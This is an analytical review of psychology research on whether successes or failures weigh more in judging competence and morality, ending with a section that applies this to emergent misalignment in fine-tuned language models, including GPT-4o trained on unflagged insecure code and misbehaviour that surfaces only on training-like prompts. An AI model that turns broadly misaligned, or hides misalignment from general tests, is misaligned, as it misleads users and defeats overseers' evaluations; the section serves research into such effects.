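This might explain the result of Tausch and colleagues. Rusconi and colleagues think their procedure most likely led participants to think of moderate behavior. Everyday clever acts, such as following a complicated recipe, are closer to the easy problem than to the hard one. If participants thought of both easy and hard tasks, the two asymmetries could partly cancel, and the negativity effect would shrink or disappear without any change in how people weigh evidence. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by telling participants which tasks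 to consider.

Tausch and colleagues also asked how likely people with a trait were to act against it. Rusconi and colleagues consider those answers consistent with the hierarchical schema. So participants may have held the beliefs from which Reeder and Brewer derived the positivity effect without showing the effect when they judged how easily a trait can be confirmed. The third study by Tausch and colleagues examined two possible influences on those judgments, the range of behavior people expect from someone with the trait and the goals of the person judging. If goals matter, beliefs about behavior alone won't predict the judgments. For instance, a manager afraid of hiring someone incompetent might ask for several good pieces of work but reject an applicant after one bad one.

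*The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences* looked for the asymmetry in inferences that people make without being asked. Its two experiments used 12 sentences, three each for positive warmth, negative warmth, positive competence and negative competence. The competence sentences included the fair comparison between tasks of different difficulty, in which one person solves an extremely difficult question in half a minute and another fails to solve a simple problem in a whole morning.

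In the first experiment, 40 Chinese undergraduates read each sentence for a second and a half. They then saw a word and had to say, as quickly and accurately as possible, whether it had been in the sentence. After the sentence about the difficult question, for example, the word was "clever," which the sentence had implied but not contained. Someone who had thought "clever" while reading should take longer to answer no or make more mistakes.

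The second experiment tested whether people attach the trait to the person who acted. Eighty other undergraduates at the same university saw photographs of faces, each with a sentence about that person. Later they saw the faces with trait words and had to say whether each word had appeared with that face. A student who had inferred that someone was clever might falsely remember reading "clever" with that person's photograph. To allow for guessing, the researchers subtracted the rate of false memories for the same kind of word paired with the wrong face.

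| Trait implied by the sentence | Time to reject the word | Mistakes in the first experiment | Extra false memories in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive warmth | 852 ms | 1.7% | 18 points |
| Negative warmth | 963 ms | 8.3% | 37 points |
| Positive competence | 858 ms | 0% | 16 points |
| Negative competence | 877 ms | 2.5% | 12 points |

For warmth, negative acts had larger effects on every measure. Students took 111 milliseconds longer to reject words like "selfish" than words like "helpful," and negative acts led to about twice as many extra false memories as positive acts. For competence, the differences were small and inconsistent. Negative acts led to slightly slower answers, which would suggest a negativity effect, but positive acts led to slightly more false memories.

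The paper reports no direct test of positive against negative competence. It compared warmth with competence, separately for positive and negative acts, and found that warmth produced stronger inferences for negative acts but not for positive ones. This shows that the two kinds of trait differ in their asymmetry, but one would expect the same pattern whether competence had a small negativity effect, no asymmetry or a positivity effect. The four-point difference in false memories is also well within what chance could produce, unless students' scores for positive and negative competence were very strongly correlated.

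The mistakes in the first experiment are even weaker evidence. The 40 students each responded to three sentences of each type, giving 120 answers per type, so the percentages correspond to only two, ten, zero and three mistakes. Another problem with the reaction times is that each type of sentence came with different trait words, some of which may be slower to reject after any sentence. The second experiment is better protected against this because it subtracted the false memories for trait words shown with the wrong face.

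The way the sentences were matched also made it hard for the study to find a positivity effect. In a pilot study, 32 people rated how strongly each sentence implied its trait, and the researchers checked that the four types of sentence had equal ratings. This suited their purpose of comparing how readily people infer traits spontaneously. But how strongly an act implies a trait is close to what the positivity effect is about. If people normally infer more about ability from a brilliant solution than from an equally extreme blunder, matching the sentences on that rating requires a weaker success or a worse blunder, which may remove much of the effect before the experiment begins.

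## When does the reversal fail to appear?

The most direct evidence against the reversal comes from the three experiments by Jørgensen and colleagues. They asked students at Lund University in Sweden to imagine having just moved to a new neighborhood and forming impressions of eight people there. The students read about one act by one neighbor, rated that neighbor, and moved on to a different neighbor, until they had read about ten acts by each. The first act was always neutral. A mainly competent neighbor then did five competent things and two fairly incompetent ones, with two more neutral acts in between. A mainly incompetent neighbor did five incompetent things and two fairly competent ones, again with two neutral acts in between.

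In the second experiment, 96 students rated the neighbors' competence. From the first rating to the last, ratings of the competent neighbors rose by 18.3 points on the 100-point scale, and ratings of the incompetent neighbors fell by 19.8. The small difference is in the opposite direction from a positivity effect, and chance could easily have produced it.

A study that is too small can miss a real effect. Jørgensen and colleagues calculated that even 72 participants, the number in each of the other two experiments, would usually be enough to detect a small to medium effect. Their printed figures give a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 2.5 points in favor of success to about 5.5 points in favor of failure.

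The mixed lists also made the test more sensitive. If successes had counted for more, they would have raised the competent neighbors' ratings further and kept the incompetent neighbors' ratings from falling as far. If the effects of the acts add up, and a clearly competent act counts twice as much as a fairly competent one, as in the researchers' scoring, then successes that weighed only 10% more than failures would have produced a gap of about 3 points, just outside the interval.

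(The paper also reports correlations between the acts and the ratings, but it prints the same two values, .36 and .37, for the warmth experiment and the competence experiment. One pair may be a copying error, so the changes in ratings are the safer evidence.)

The third experiment gave 72 students 17 acts for each neighbor, covering both warmth and competence. Competence ratings rose by 9.9 points for competent neighbors and fell by 11.8 for incompetent ones, and the difference was again not significant. The results for warmth were less consistent. In the first experiment, warmth ratings fell by 22.1 points for cold neighbors and rose by 19.0 for warm ones, a nonsignificant difference in the direction of a negativity effect. In the third, they rose by 18.0 for warm neighbors and fell by only 12.9 for cold ones, a significant difference in the opposite direction.

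The result for competence is harder to reconcile with Reeder and Brewer's schema when one looks at the acts used. One of the incompetent acts was forgetting to bring warm clothes on a winter holiday, and one of the fairly incompetent ones was getting tongue-tied when meeting a new employer. The schema allows able people such lapses, so observers should largely excuse them. Yet lists mainly of such acts lowered the ratings at least as much as lists of competent acts raised them.

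### What the forecasts can show

Students in the first experiment predicted that warm neighbors would be 35 points more likely to do the warm things than the cold things, but that cold neighbors would be only 10.5 points more likely to do the cold things than the warm things. Jørgensen and colleagues take this as a sign that warm acts had more influence, although they advise caution.

A simpler explanation is that the students thought warm acts were more likely in general, by about 12 points on average across all the neighbors. The warm neighbors' acts raised this gap by about 23 points and the cold neighbors' acts lowered it by about 23, but these changes have to be equal because 12 is the midpoint between the two groups. Finding out which acts had more influence would require the students' forecasts for a neighbor who had done only neutral things, and the experiment didn't include one.

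The same problem affects the forecasts of competence. In the second experiment, the gap favored competent acts by 14.4 points for competent neighbors and incompetent acts by 9.2 points for incompetent neighbors. This looks like a weak positivity effect, which narrowly missed significance, but the same pattern would appear if the students gave equal weight to both kinds of act and thought competent behavior slightly more common.

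When students rated a neighbor, the computer always set the slider to their previous rating of that neighbor. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that this reminder may have reduced any asymmetry. Students might have moved the slider by a similar amount each time. The researchers reply that the forecasting task had no reminder, and the expected asymmetries did not appear there either. But the forecasts can't be used to tell which acts weighed more, so the reminder may still have reduced an asymmetry in the ratings.

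### Do the acts have to be extreme?

Jørgensen and colleagues chose to study everyday behavior, whereas some earlier studies had used acts as extreme as murdering one's grandmother and dumping her body in a river. If the reversal depends on such extreme acts, an experiment about shopping lists and Trivial Pursuit wouldn't show it.

Wojciszke, Brycz and Borkenau (1993), in *Effects of information content and evaluative extremity on positivity and negativity biases*, varied how extreme the acts were. According to Rusconi and colleagues, participants who judged morality from extreme acts read about two very good and two very bad acts by the same person. For example, Paul returned the extra money when a shop assistant gave him too much change, but he also caused an accident and ran away. Other participants read about moderate acts, such as admitting to an examiner that he didn't know an answer,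 or pushing to the front of a long queue.

Jørgensen and colleagues summarize the overall result as a negativity effect for extreme acts and a positivity effect for moderate ones. But judgments of morality and competence still differed. Judgments of morality showed a negativity effect when the acts were extreme but not when they were moderate, while judgments of competence showed a positivity effect when the acts were moderate. Neither Jørgensen and colleagues nor Rusconi and colleagues separately describe the result for extreme acts of competence and incompetence. The study therefore supports the full reversal only if one compares judgments of morality from extreme acts with judgments of competence from moderate ones.

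Diagnosticity can explain the change for morality. Many decent people have pushed into a queue at some point, but few have fled from an accident they caused. An observer who believes this should learn much more about a person from the second act. The comparison may not have been quite fair, though, because a negativity effect requires the positive and negative acts to be equally extreme, and returning surplus change seems much less extreme than fleeing an accident.

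The result for competence is harder to explain. Under the schema, people without ability hardly ever perform brilliantly, so its predictions are firmest for extreme acts. It gives no obvious reason to expect the positivity effect with moderate acts. And if moderate acts do produce the effect, Jørgensen and colleagues should have found it, as they point out. One difference is that Wojciszke and colleagues described one person by a few good and bad acts, while the students in Lund kept track of eight people at once. It is unclear whether this explains the discrepancy.

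### How often do fair people act unfairly?

Rusconi and colleagues studied moderate traits and acts in the other direction, from trait to act. Like Reeder, Henderson and Sullivan, they named a trait and asked what a person with that trait would do. For example, they asked how likely a fair person is to act unfairly, and how likely an unfair person is to act fairly.

They subtracted the second answer from the first and called the result a *restrictiveness index*. Let *b* be the chance that a person with the good trait acts badly, and *g* the chance that a person with the bad trait acts well. The index is then

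$$R = b - g.$$

A positive index means that people with the good trait have more freedom to act out of character than people with the bad trait. The schema suggests a positive index for competence and a negative one for morality, although it offers less guidance on moderate traits and acts than on extreme ones.

The index also has a consequence for diagnosticity. Suppose that an observer starts out undecided about whether someone has the trait, and that every act is either good or bad. By the equation that relates an outcome's probability to its weight, a good act should then move his belief further than a bad one by a factor of

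$$\frac{1+R}{1-R}.$$

A positive index therefore implies a positivity effect for any trait. If fair people act unfairly 40% of the time and unfair people act fairly 30% of the time (invented numbers), fair people are twice as likely as unfair people to act fairly, but unfair people are only 1.75 times as likely as fair people to act unfairly.

Forty-eight Italian students in Study 1 gave percentage answers to questions about 8 competence traits and 15 moral traits. In Study 4, a sample of 221 people in Italy and the United States answered similar questions about 6 traits. The table converts the average answers into the relative weight a good act should have.

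| Traits | Restrictiveness index (percentage points) | Weight of a good act relative to a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, Study 1 | 4.4 | 1.09 |
| Intelligent or stupid only, Study 1 | 18.3 | 1.45 |
| Morality, Study 1 | 5.6 | 1.12 |
| Competence, Study 4 | 7 | 1.15 |
| Morality, Study 4 | 3 | 1.06 |

All of these indices differ significantly from zero except the one for the 8 competence traits in Study 1. They imply that good acts should count slightly more than bad ones for both morality and competence. This gives some support to the bottom row of the classic table, where success weighs more than failure, but the top row, where immoral acts weigh more than moral ones, does not hold for moderate acts. So the reversal can also fail because judgments of morality follow the same pattern as judgments of competence.

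Intelligence is the exception to the small index values. In Study 1, the index was 18.3 for "intelligent" and "stupid," compared with 4.0 for "efficient" and "inefficient" and 2.7 for "competent" and "incompetent." Success should therefore weigh almost 50% more than failure in judgments of intelligence, but hardly any more in judgments of efficiency.

In Study 3, 88 participants, mostly students, rated how often people perform concrete acts, such as how often a sincere person omits some information and how often an insincere person tells the truth. On a scale from 0 to 10, the index was 0.3 for morality and −0.1 for competence, and only the first differed significantly from zero. The participants thought an efficient person would take too long over a piece of work about as often as an inefficient one would keep to working hours and instructions. They did not answer in probabilities, so one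 can't convert these figures into relative weights. Still, the results go against the usual reversal, because the asymmetry in favor of good acts appeared for morality and not for competence.

### A problem with Study 2

Study 2 seemed to show the same thing more clearly. Rusconi and colleagues asked 52 students how many times out of ten a person would act out of character, and how many people out of ten have each trait. They combined the answers into a new index that accounted for how common the acts were. The index was 0.10 for morality, clearly above zero, and −0.03 for competence, close to symmetry.

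The new index does not measure what the old one did. It takes the difference between how often people in general act badly and how often people with the good trait do, then subtracts the corresponding difference for good acts and people with the bad trait. If *s* is the share of people who have the good trait, these two differences are

$$|(1-s)(1-b-g)| \quad \text{and} \quad |s(1-b-g)|,$$

so the index is

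$$R_r = (1-2s)\,|1-b-g|.$$

Whether the index is positive or negative depends only on *s*. It is positive if the participant thinks that fewer than half of people have the good trait, and negative if they think that more than half do. For example, a participant might believe that 40% of people are fair, that fair people act unfairly 30% of the time, and that unfair people act fairly 30% of the time. Their index would be 0.08, even though they believe that both kinds of people are equally likely to act out of character.

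Consistent with this, the participants thought that significantly fewer than half of people have the good moral traits, while their estimates for competence were close to half. The difference between the domains in Study 2 is therefore a difference in participants' beliefs about how common morality and competence are. It is not evidence about whether fair people are freer to act unfairly than unfair people are to act fairly.

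Rusconi and colleagues then combined all four studies, with 409 participants, in a small meta-analysis. It found a positive asymmetry for both morality and competence, and no significant difference between them. The morality result includes the misleading index from Study 2. Studies 2 and 3 showed slight negative asymmetries for competence, so the competence result depends mostly on Study 4, which had more than half of the participants. The size of the competence effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives a standardized effect of 0.43, but the largest in any of the four studies was 0.35, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

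Rusconi and colleagues suggest that people expect lapses from moral people to protect themselves, since it is safer to suspect a decent person than to trust a bad one. That could explain the expectations, but someone who already expects decent people to act unfairly now and then should be less shocked by an unfair act and learn less from it. Rusconi and colleagues think that observers may still react strongly to immoral acts, especially extreme ones. If they do, something other than the expectations measured here must be the reason.

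### A reputation for intelligence

Rothbart and Park (1986) found, in *On the confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts*, that "intelligent," like "honest," is hard to earn and easy to lose. This seems to contradict the reversal more directly. But the finding is compatible with the positivity effect, because deciding whether a word applies is different from learning from a single act. An observer may demand more certainty before using one word than another. In the hard-problem example, where a success moves belief about twice as far as a failure, an undecided observer who requires 95% confidence to call a student able needs two successes. If he would call her unable at 70% confidence, he needs only one failure, even though a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

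Different standards don't explain why the word would be easy to lose, since after two successes on the hard problem it would take three failures to bring the observer's confidence back below 95%. Rothbart and Park offer a reason that doesn't depend on how much each act counts. There are generally more occasions to disconfirm positive traits than negative ones, and the disconfirming acts are easier to imagine. A teacher may have dozens of chances a day to say something foolish and very few to say something brilliant. Even if each foolish remark counted for little, she could lose her reputation by making many of them.

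Rusconi and colleagues similarly argue that if moral people sometimes act immorally, they give others more occasions to doubt them. This is compatible with the positive index only if one separates the number of bad acts from the weight of each. The more often observers expect moral people to misbehave, the less each bad act should count against them.

Traits also differ in how consistently someone must act to keep a reputation for them. *Keeping up impressions* describes earlier research on this property, called *scope*. A high-scope trait such as "kind" requires frequent kind behavior. The paper suggests that a man might lose his reputation for being agreeable after one argumentative meeting, while a woman would probably keep her reputation for being outgoing after being a little reserved once.

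"Intelligent" could describe someone who nearly always acts sensibly or someone who can solve very hard problems. A stupid mistake is strong evidence against the first but hardly matters for the second. Reeder and Brewer's schema describes the second meaning, but a participant asked how many examples it takes to confirm or disconfirm that someone is intelligent may well have the first in mind. This ambiguity could explain why the two lines of research contradict each other.

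### Impressions of friends and colleagues

Most of these experiments describe strangers in a sentence or two, but most people judge ability in other circumstances. In *What are my friends really like?*, Silver, Yu and colleagues studied 142 people in groups whose members mostly knew each other already. Each group spent about an hour solving a series of puzzles together in a virtual escape room, and its members rated one another before the game, right after it and a week later.

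On a scale from 0 to 10, the average competence rating rose from 7.58 before the game to 8.07 right after it, then fell to 7.79 a week later. Of the individual ratings, 61% rose and 26% fell. Players who contributed more solutions received higher ratings afterward.

Silver and colleagues connect the increase with earlier evidence that people revise judgments of competence upward more easily than downward, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Every group finished the game, with hints if necessary, so the players mostly saw their friends succeed. Ratings of sociability, which here included kindness and humility, rose as well. A test of the positivity effect would have to compare players who did better than their friends expected with players who did worse by the same amount.

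In *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* (Li, Daunizeau and colleagues, 2026), participants did see both improvement and decline. For six days, people with managerial experience received a few pieces of information a day about a fictitious employee and a vacation house. The news about the employee went from good to bad for some participants and from bad to good for others. Participants gave extra weight to information that went against their first impression, and more so when the change was for the worse.

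This looks like a negativity effect in a setting closer to daily life, but it does not separate competence from morality. Li and colleagues note that most of the employee's bad acts were moral failings and that incompetent acts might show the reverse. But their second experiment, which had 97 participants and a better design, found no significant difference between the employee and the house. A house can't be dishonest, so the moral content of the bad acts probably isn't the whole explanation.

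### Where the evidence for the reversal is best

In judgments of morality, the negativity effect is easiest to find when the immoral act is extreme. With moderate acts, Wojciszke and colleagues found that the effect disappeared, and the expectations Rusconi and colleagues measured showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

For competence, the kind of trait may matter more than how extreme the acts are. According to the schema, people can't do brilliant work just by wanting to. This is plausible for intelligence, where Rusconi and colleagues found their largest asymmetry, but much less so for efficiency, because an inefficient person can finish a job on time if he makes the effort. Nearly anyone can also pack properly for a holiday. An experiment that mixes such acts with feats of intelligence may therefore show little or no positivity effect, even if observers give extra weight to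 the feats.

The way researchers ask the question also matters. The positivity effect is most likely to appear when participants judge one specific ability from particular acts, and less likely when they decide whether a word like "intelligent" applies or form an overall opinion of someone. This difference doesn't explain the null results from Lund, because those students did judge a single trait from particular acts. Repeating that experiment with very hard intellectual feats and equally extreme blunders, and without the reminder of earlier ratings, would show whether the choice of acts was responsible.

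## How far does one good or bad act spread to a person's other traits?

A brilliant geometry proof may change an observer's opinion of a student's skill at geometry more than an equally extreme blunder would, but how much either would change his opinion of her skill at chemistry or her honesty is a separate question.

For a consistent observer, there is a simple link between strength and spread. Let *G* mean that the student is good at geometry and *C* that she is good at chemistry, and suppose that the proof bears on her chemistry only through what it reveals about her geometry. The change in the observer's belief about her chemistry is then

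$$\Delta_C = \big[P(C \mid G) - P(C \mid \text{not } G)\big] \times \Delta_G.$$

The bracket is how much more common he thinks chemistry ability is among students who are good at geometry than among the rest. If he thinks 70% of the good geometry students are good at chemistry and 30% of the others are (invented numbers), the bracket is 0.4. In the hard-problem example, a success raised his belief that she is good at geometry by 42 points and a failure lowered it by 20, so his belief that she is good at chemistry should rise by about 17 points after a success and fall by 8 after a failure.

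The bracket is the same after a success and after a failure, so for this observer a positivity effect in one skill carries over to other skills in the same proportion, but is smaller. If people generalize more from failures than from successes, either they don't reason this way or they treat the failure as direct evidence about the other skill. For example, they might take a blunder as a sign that the student never pays attention to anything.

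### From morality to ability, and back

Mattavelli, Brambilla and colleagues (2026), in *If Immoral Then Unable*, ran four experiments with 1,418 participants on how judgments of morality and ability affect each other. In the first, participants came up with moral, immoral, skilled and inept acts, then rated the moral and immoral acts for ability and the skilled and inept acts for morality. Immoral acts lowered judgments of ability more than inept acts lowered judgments of morality, which the researchers call an asymmetric horn effect. The halo effect of good acts was about the same in both directions.

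The classic table predicts the first result but not the second. If the observer thinks that half of all people are moral and half are able, the bracket in the equation has the same value in both directions, so only the strength of each act matters. In the earlier examples, a theft changes belief about morality by 47 points and a failure changes belief about ability by 20, so the theft should also have the larger effect on the other trait. Solving a hard problem should also improve the observer's opinion of a person's honesty more than leaving a wallet alone improves the observer's opinion of a person's ability. Mattavelli and colleagues found no sign of this, so the data again support only half of the reversal.

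However, their participants chose the acts, and someone who has to think of a moral act may well think of a hard test of morality, such as donating a kidney. That would remove the predicted difference between the halos.

The asymmetric horn effect appeared again in two further experiments and was stronger for extreme acts than for moderate ones. In the last experiment, participants found immoral acts more threatening than inept ones, and this partly explained the asymmetry. Threat could plausibly explain why people want to avoid a thief, but it is less clear why it would make them think he is bad at his job.

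Stellar and Willer, in *Unethical and Inept?*, offer a different explanation, based on six studies with 1,567 participants. In their pilot survey, 82% of 98 adults said that a man's private wrongdoing was irrelevant to his competence at work in every case they considered. The cases were a waiter who shoplifted, an engineer who neglected an elderly parent and a doctor who cheated on his wife.

People didn't judge that way when they read about particular men. In one study, students rated how well three men would do their jobs, then rated them again about twenty minutes later with a moral or immoral act added to each description. On a scale from 0 to 10, the immoral acts lowered the ratings by 1.17 points on average, and the moral acts raised them by only 0.37. In another study, participants read that a man had cheated on a laboratory task, that he had passed up a chance to cheat, or nothing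 about cheating. Cheating lowered his rating as a student and employee by about a point on a seven-point scale, but passing up the chance made no difference, which fits the wallet example.

Stellar and Willer think the link is *social intelligence*, or skill at understanding and dealing with other people. Someone who betrays a friend seems to misjudge other people's feelings or the damage to his own reputation, and most jobs require some skill with people. In support of this, cheating lowered ratings of the cheater's teamwork and leadership more than ratings of driving or studying. In a study of 41 positive traits, moral information also affected judgments of social traits more than less social ones.

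Other results from the same paper fit less well. Participants watched a man receive 40 dollars through another player's trust and either share the money or keep it all. They then guessed how well he would do at building a tower. His selfishness affected their guesses about equally whether he was to build it alone or in a group, although social intelligence should matter more in a group. (The paper describes rank 1 as the best performance, yet it prints an average rank of 38 for the selfish man and 74 for the one who shared. One of the two is presumably the wrong way round.)

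The last study tested the explanation directly by telling some participants that the man was highly socially intelligent. Participants who weren't told this rated the immoral man's competence 0.88 points below the moral man's. Among those who were told, the gap was 0.30 points and no longer significant. But the difference between the two gaps wasn't significant either, so it could be due to chance.

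A failure also affects judgments of a person's morality, at least when it hurts someone. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, Stasiuk, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2023) asked 413 Polish participants to judge a financial advisor, a car mechanic or a physician. The expert had either solved a client's problem or made a mistake, and had wanted either to help or to make money. Mistakes and selfish motives each changed ratings of both competence and morality. A client who loses a mortgage because of a badly completed form may suspect that the advisor didn't care enough to check it, and such carelessness is partly a moral failing.

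### Do good impressions spread further than bad ones?

*Halo Effects in Trait Assessment Depend on Information Valence* (Graef and Unkelbach, 2016) reports the opposite asymmetry. Its four experiments used *agency* traits, which concern getting things done, and *communion* traits, which concern relations with others. Good information about one kind of trait improved judgments of the other, but bad information affected only judgments of the same kind of trait. In the example from the paper's subtitle, honesty makes a person seem industrious, but lying doesn't make them seem lazy.

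They explain this by the greater similarity of good traits. If good traits resemble one another, someone with one should seem more likely to have the rest. Bad traits vary more, so having one is a weaker sign of having others. Alves suggests that this difference arises because most qualities have one good range with a bad range on either side. A soldier can be cowardly or reckless, for instance, and these faults have little in common, while brave soldiers all avoid both.

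This works less well for ability, because a student can hardly be too good at geometry. Still, a problem often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so failures may vary more than successes do.

In *Inferential Costs of Trait Centrality in Impression Formation*, Nunes, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2017) report a result that they consider consistent with Graef and Unkelbach's. They read 73 students in Lisbon a description of someone with nine social traits and one intellectual trait, or the reverse. The students then ticked other traits that would fit the person. When the single trait was good, they ticked good traits of the same kind (social or intellectual) more often than bad ones, by 43 percentage points. When it was bad, they still ticked good traits of that kind more often, but by only 5 points.

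As with the forecasts in Lund, there is no neutral baseline, so we can't tell which trait had more influence. If students who hear nothing about someone's intellect tick good intellectual traits 24 points more often than bad ones, the good trait and the bad trait each moved that gap by 19 points.

Graef and Unkelbach's finding that bad information about one kind of trait doesn't spread to other kinds is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which immoral people seemed incompetent. The researchers' choice of traits may partly explain the conflict. Laziness isn't a lack of ability, and a thief can be both hardworking and good at his job. Communion also includes warmth, and when Stellar and Willer varied a man's warmth rather than his morality, his competence ratings did not change significantly. How extreme the acts were may also matter, since Mattavelli and colleagues found that moderate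 wrongs spread less asymmetrically than extreme ones.

### How firmly do people hold a bad impression?

An impression can also spread by making an observer less sure of their other opinions. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, had participants repeatedly predict whether someone would give a stranger additional painful electric shocks for more money. The "bad" person required £0.43 for each extra shock, and the "good" one £2.40. After each prediction, participants learned what the person had chosen, and they regularly rated the person's character and their own uncertainty about it.

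Participants were less certain about the bad person and changed their beliefs about him more readily. The researchers matched the choices so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally well about both people, so differences in diagnosticity can't explain this.

In a study with 220 participants, half predicted the scores of a good and a bad basketball player instead. Their beliefs about the two players were about equally volatile. This null result is little evidence for or against the positivity effect for competence, because the researchers had removed the difference in diagnosticity that is supposed to produce it.

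Another 189 participants learned about the morality and basketball skill of the same two people, who were about equally good at the game. Participants' beliefs about the bad person's skill were more volatile than their beliefs about the good person's skill. This difference was about a third as large as the one for morality. Participants held their opinion of the bad person's playing less firmly, but they did not show a horn effect, which would mean thinking he played worse.

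A final study with 364 participants examined how people respond when someone's behavior changes. After an improvement, participants revised their view of a bad person more than their view of a good one, but they still reacted about twice as strongly to behavior that got worse as to behavior that got better. As Siegel and colleagues point out, taking money for shocks that are painful but not dangerous is a fairly mild wrong, and people may be much less willing to revise their opinion of a murderer.

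### From one skill to another

Inferring a person's competence at one skill from their competence at another is the closest human parallel to a model that does good work on one subject and is then given a different one. There is little evidence on how people do this. Mercier and colleagues showed that adults make sensible inferences about how someone will do on other arithmetic problems from how they did on one, but those problems all involve a single skill.

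In one of their studies, Stellar and Willer had some of the 490 students read a control story in which a man either quickly became good at something unrelated to his work, such as swimming or painting, or failed to learn it. The students then rated how good he was at his job. The average rating was 6.63 after the success and 6.29 after the failure, a difference just short of statistical significance. Students who instead read about moral or immoral acts gave average ratings of 7.40 and 4.57, a difference about eight times as large.

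The moral acts were more extreme, as Stellar and Willer acknowledge, and being slow to learn to swim is a minor failure. Every group in the study also read something about the man's hobbies, so the study can't show whether the success raised the ratings, the failure lowered them, or both.

Koenig and Jaswal's *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence* did include a neutral comparison, but its participants were three and four years old. In one study, 32 children heard that one woman was an animal doctor and dog expert. She called dogs by their breed names, while another woman made obvious remarks about how they looked. In a second study, 32 other children heard that one woman knew hardly anything about dogs. She called every dog a cat, while another woman just said she liked each dog. In both studies, the two women then gave conflicting made-up names for new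 dogs or unfamiliar artifacts, and the children chose which woman to ask and whose name to accept.

| Choice between | Preferred woman | New dogs | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog expert and less expert woman | Expert | 64% | 44% |
| Neutral woman and incompetent woman | Neutral | 65% | 67% |

A child choosing at random would score 50%. The expert's advantage therefore disappeared outside her subject, but the incompetent woman's disadvantage was just as large with artifacts as with dogs. If success spread further than failure, we would expect the opposite. Each percentage comes from only 12 to 14 children, those who remembered which woman was which, and the difference in pattern between the two studies is borderline significant (*p* = .05).

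Koenig and Jaswal suggest that a general negativity bias explains the result. But the two women's performances also differed in how much special knowledge they required. Telling a Basenji from an Akita takes training, and the children heard where the expert had trained. Almost any adult can tell a dog from a cat, so a woman who gets this wrong may be confused about many other things, or may not be trying to tell the truth. The researchers accept that the children could have inferred something other than incompetence.

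This difference might arise whenever researchers compare success at a hard task with failure at an easy one. Hard tasks often require special training, which can explain the success, whereas failing at something nearly everyone can do suggests a broad problem. The success could then be stronger evidence about the skill being tested, while the failure affected judgments of more of the person's other skills. A success would affect judgments of more skills if it seemed to come from general intelligence, for example if someone with no training solved a kind of problem she had never seen.

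Not all the evidence from children agrees. Koenig and Jaswal describe an earlier experiment by Taylor, Esbensen and Bennett in which four-year-olds tended to think that a boy known as an animal expert would also know how a carburetor works. Koenig and Jaswal suspect that "animal expert" sounds broader than "dog expert," and note that the earlier result came from a single yes-or-no question. Hermes (2018) later wrote that children avoid incompetent people on unrelated subjects but don't favor experts on them, citing Koenig and Jaswal's own study.

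### A narrow success, a narrow failure and a narrow wrong

A client who knows an accountant only through one brilliant tax return will probably trust her with other returns and perhaps with a company's books. Unless the return struck him as a sign of exceptional intelligence, he has little reason to expect her to be good at chemistry, because her training explains the quality of her work. He may also think her a little more honest, since displays of high ability improve judgments of morality.

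If a client finds an elementary addition mistake in the tax return his accountant prepared, he will doubt her other accounts. He may also doubt her ability to do anything that requires care, and doubt that she cares about her clients. The mistake could affect his view of more of her traits than a brilliant return would, but the evidence for this comes mainly from research with a few dozen preschoolers.

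If she falsified the return to steal from him, he will expect her to be dishonest elsewhere and will probably rate her ability lower too, even at things that have nothing to do with tax. Of the three cases, this one has the best evidence that a single act affects judgments of many other traits. It is also the only one in which the return might be technically excellent, and a client who noticed that could reasonably conclude that she was a very good accountant.

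## What would a fine-tuned model do if it judged as people do?

A client who finds a serious mistake in his tax return has to decide whether his accountant is careless or dishonest. On the human-mimicry account, the same distinction should matter when a researcher fine-tunes a model on bad work.

The best-known evidence for the account is the insecure-code experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code that contained security holes but did not mention them. In one example, the program copied a file as the user had asked but also gave everyone with access to the computer permission to change the copy. Afterward, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind. It also gave misaligned answers to the eight questions on other subjects 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a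 newer model, gave misaligned answers to these questions about 50% of the time.

The researchers used GPT-4o to rate how well each answer agreed with human values, and they discarded incoherent answers. Their rating instructions allowed a completely wrong answer to get full marks for coherence, so we can't tell from the 20% figure whether the model also became worse at subjects such as chemistry or tax.

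In one control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for example for teaching. Models fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the same way, and neither did models fine-tuned on secure code.

The code was the same whether or not the user had asked for security holes, so the code alone can't explain the difference. But the request changes what the code implies about its author. A helpful programmer seldom puts a security hole in an ordinary program, while a saboteur often does, so an unrequested hole is strong evidence of sabotage. If a teacher asks for the hole, both would write it, so it isn't evidence of either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent during fine-tuning leads to emergent misalignment.

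The control could also mean that the model learned to misbehave only when a request resembles the ones in training. The eight questions don't mention security holes, so they might not trigger it. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues that supports this reading. Requests that made the bad behavior acceptable hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the training data.

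The effect of another dataset from Betley and colleagues is harder to explain without considering the author of the training data. A model instructed to be evil continued lists of numbers, often with numbers that have bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers deleted the instructions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 of these lists. The fine-tuned model again showed emergent misalignment, most strongly when questions were formatted like the training data. The lists could hardly harm anyone, but they can hint at the kind of author who would choose those numbers.

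### A persona from before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning makes a certain kind of author more probable, the model must already be able to represent that kind of author. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts this idea with a simpler one, in which the weight changes that produce bad answers on one subject also affect answers on other subjects as a side effect.

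Nadaf studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion weights. As the model processes a text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Nadaf ran the model on a set of answers after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and again after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same both times, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

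Nadaf kept the few directions in which the activations differed most. Together, these directions form a *subspace*, a small part of the space of all possible activations. The subspaces for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped more than 600 times as much as random subspaces would.

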